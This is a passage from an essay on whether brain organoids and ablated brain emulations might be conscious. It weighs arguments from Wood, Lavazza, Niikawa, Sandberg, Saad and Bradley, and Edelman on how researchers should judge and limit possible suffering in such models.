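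Like the researcher, many scientists argue from missing features. In *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out sceptics' reasons for doubting that organoids are conscious. Organoids have no hippocampus, no cerebellum and no two-sided cortex with distinct lobes. They have far fewer neurons than a human brain and typically no contact with the world. The International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts organoids from some ethical oversight because it sees no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in them.

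Wood and colleagues reply that the list of missing features is shrinking. Laboratories have grown organoids with immune cells and with distinct layers of cortex, and are working on blood vessels. Lavazza describes organoids that respond to light, and others whose nerve fibres made a muscle contract through a piece of mouse spinal cord. After ten months in culture, organoids produced electrical patterns so similar to those of premature babies that a program trained on the babies' patterns could estimate an organoid's age. Wood and colleagues also reject the claim that consciousness requires sensory input, since people have experiences when they dream. They ask sceptics to justify assuming that consciousness, of all the brain's functions, would fail to appear as organoids mature.

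This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the missing features settle the matter, but it is weaker as a case for consciousness, because shifting the burden of proof adds no evidence. Lavazza warns that the electrical patterns do not mean that organoids have the experiences premature babies may have. Wood and colleagues also treat coordinated activity across an organoid as a sign that consciousness may be developing. Nobody knows how reliable that marker is outside human brains, which weakens both their suspicion and the researcher's claim that its absence proves there is no consciousness.

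Their argument from growth doesn't apply to most ablated models. They claim that an organoid has its own programme of development and will keep maturing unless something stops it. A simulation with fixed wiring has no such tendency. An emulation that included the brain's growth and plasticity might, and the researcher would then have to keep preventing the missing feature from returning.

Wood and colleagues limit their concern to organoids that contain several brain regions, because those that model a single region may lack the integrated architecture that some theories require. A researcher who simulated only a hippocampus might seek a similar exemption. Workspace theory could support it, but integrated information theory does not. Wood and colleagues explain that the latter sets such a low threshold for minimal consciousness that very simple systems might meet it. A single region with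 feedback loops should therefore count as minimally conscious under that theory, whether it is living tissue or a simulation on brain-like hardware.

Lavazza proposes using organoids to test theories of consciousness. Biologists can already grow separate brain regions and join them, so they could build a brain piece by piece instead of taking one apart. But as he acknowledges, scientists detect consciousness mainly through what people say. An experimenter who joined two regions would see the activity change but would need a theory to decide whether an experience had begun. Lavazza also thinks that manipulating human organoids would be ethically very questionable if anyone suspected they were becoming conscious, and that using primate organoids instead might raise the same problem.

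Niikawa and colleagues suggest that if theories disagree about whether something is conscious, and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good, people should assume that it is conscious. They can then discuss the easier question of what kinds of experience it might have, and especially whether any would be unpleasant.

If this rule were applied to the eight models, the researcher's work on H would be almost irrelevant. At least one theory allows that H is conscious, so she would have to treat it as conscious, just like the intact model. The rule is also very broad, because it applies wherever there is any disagreement, however small. Panpsychists think that even the smallest physical things are conscious, so there is disagreement about almost everything. Niikawa and colleagues limit this problem by allowing people to set the rule aside when its harms are out of proportion to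 its benefits, as they might be if it blocked research that patients needed. But to weigh the harms against the benefits, people would have to ask how likely H is to be conscious, which is the question the rule was meant to avoid.

### Treating an emulation like the original animal

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes Sandberg as saying that an emulation "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". Under this proposal, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, people should assume that pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse is also cruel.

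Unlike the rule for organoids, this one lets evidence about a particular model change how people treat it. A researcher would therefore need to know whether a missing marker counts as evidence against consciousness. Sandberg told Ars Technica that a simple case of such evidence would be a simulation whose internal electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's. Activity like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that the simulation was not conscious, he said, although by then it would be close enough to worry him. Ars Technica notes that people would use the same kind of evidence for a biological animal.

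By that standard, model G could qualify while it stayed in its sleep-like state, since its activity would resemble that of a sleeping brain. A model that lacked only a monitor probably wouldn't, because its activity would look much like that of a waking brain. The standard also conflicts with the purpose of the experiment, because the less a simulation's activity resembles the animal's, the stronger the evidence that it isn't conscious and the weaker the evidence that its results apply to the animal.

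Sandberg also suggests removing suffering rather than consciousness. He told Live Science that researchers might give emulations virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Virtual painkillers could work better than real ones, he told Ars Technica, because a programmer can delete the signals that correspond to pain. This would protect a model even if it were conscious. But as Ars Technica notes, it assumes that pain is an animal's only source of suffering. A person who remembers an assault may feel terror without bodily pain, so deleting pain signals would do little for the memory researcher's model. She would also have to remove fear and distress, which are part of what she wants to treat.

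Removing parts can also create new ways to suffer. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines would probably have many defects and might experience those defects as their own. An ablated model that turned out to be conscious would have defects that the researcher introduced deliberately. It might be confused, or want things that it could no longer pursue. Removing a part can therefore make a model less likely to be conscious but increase its suffering if it is.

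### Faithful copies and altered ones

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley give a reason to prefer a faithful emulation to one with parts missing. They think people could infer what a faithful emulation experiences, and then keep it out of states in which it would suffer. A digital system passes their test if engineers could in principle turn a normally functioning human into it through a series of steps, each of which replaced no more than a tenth of the system and preserved its detailed functional organisation.

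Saad and Bradley rely on an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which scientists replace a woman's neurons with chips that do the same job while she looks at a red apple. The scientists could complete the replacement in ten large steps. If the finished digital system would have a very different experience, such as seeing green, at least one of those steps would have to change her experience considerably. The scientists could switch back and forth across that step, and the apple would seem to her to flip between colours. Yet her functional organisation would stay the same, so she would keep saying that nothing unusual was happening. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. They conclude that the digital system, if it is conscious at all, has experiences much like hers.

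The argument shows what the system's experiences would be like if it were conscious, but not that it is conscious. A supporter of integrated information theory can also reject the step that Saad and Bradley find obvious, because on that theory a person's experience could change or disappear without affecting anything she says. Saad and Bradley count this implication as a further reason to doubt the theory, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who already accepts it.

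Under their strategy, the researcher could use a faithful emulation, but not for the experiment she had in mind. In a person, recalling an assault comes with clear signs of suffering, so she would have to prevent that state in the emulation. She could still weaken the synapses behind a neutral memory, such as the way to a shop, and check how many other memories weakened too. That would answer part of her question about side effects without making anyone relive the assault.

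Saad and Bradley point out that no series of function-preserving steps leads from a normal human brain to one without a pain centre, so deleting even that part of an emulation undermines inferences from human experience to the emulation's. The same is true of removing broadcast or feedback. Either removal would make the model less likely to be conscious, but the researcher could no longer say what it would experience if it were.

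Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faithful emulation doing a neutral task has a 60% chance of being conscious and would at worst be slightly bored, which counts as 1 unit of harm. An ablated version has only a 10% chance of being conscious, but if it is, its experience could range from almost nothing to severe distress, with an average harm of 10 units. The expected harm is then 0.6 units for the faithful emulation and 1 unit for the ablated one. If the average were 5 units instead, the ablated version's expected harm would be 0.5 units, slightly less than the faithful emulation's. The comparison depends on this average, which nobody knows how to estimate because ablation removed the basis for estimating it.

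Saad and Bradley consider ablation as one way of relaxing their strategy. Digital systems would be deprived of several candidates for necessary conditions of consciousness, including a global workspace, integrated information and higher-order states. They warn that a system should probably lack these features from the beginning, because taking consciousness away from a being that has it could be bad for it in much the way that death is. A researcher following this advice would make the cuts in an emulation's stored copy before running it, rather than wake it intact and then cut its connections. Saad and Bradley also warn that removing a workspace might frustrate the system's goals so much that the overall risk of suffering increased.

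They also consider comparing digital systems with people under the influence of drugs, as well as people in a normal state. This would favour changing a model's state over cutting its wiring. If model G copied deep sleep or anaesthesia accurately enough, the researcher could compare it with people who had been in that state and described it on waking. The researcher has no similar group of people to consult about model H. Model G would have to copy more than the slow waves, though, because the argument requires the same detailed functional organisation.

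### Edelman's harmless features

In *Conscious AI is Artificial Slavery* (2026), the psychologist Shimon Edelman takes a different view of the features on the researcher's list. He thinks global workspace theory explains access to information, not experience. A phone's dialling app, he argues, accesses information all the time without being conscious in any interesting sense. He says the same of theories based on self-reference, recursive processing or a model of one's own attention. He expects no ethical problems as long as engineers build only these features into their machines.

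Workspace theorists could answer that a dialling app has no modules competing for a limited workspace and broadcasts nothing, so it isn't a counterexample to their theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini interpret the theory as covering experience, and Lamme and Rosenthal clearly intend their theories to explain experience. Edelman's example shows that access alone isn't enough for experience, but not that the more demanding conditions in these theories are insufficient.

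Edelman's claim makes the researcher's task harder. He would let engineers build broadcast and self-monitoring freely, since adding them would not make a machine feel. But if these features have nothing to do with experience, removing them would not stop a brain simulation from feeling, and they are among the features she was relying on removing.

He thinks the theories to study are those that try to explain experience itself. One is integrated information theory, which implies that her model would not be conscious on an ordinary computer. Another is dynamical emergence theory, which he helped develop and which ties experience to how a system's states unfold over time. On that theory, she would need to know whether her cuts changed the model's dynamics in the relevant way, which she couldn't learn from a list of missing parts.

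Until scientists understand what experience requires, Edelman supports both a moratorium on building systems that may become conscious and oversight of consciousness research, like the review universities already require for animal experiments. A review board would then have to decide whether an emulation with missing parts might become conscious. The researcher could list the features she had removed, but the board would still have to judge whether any of them was necessary for consciousness.
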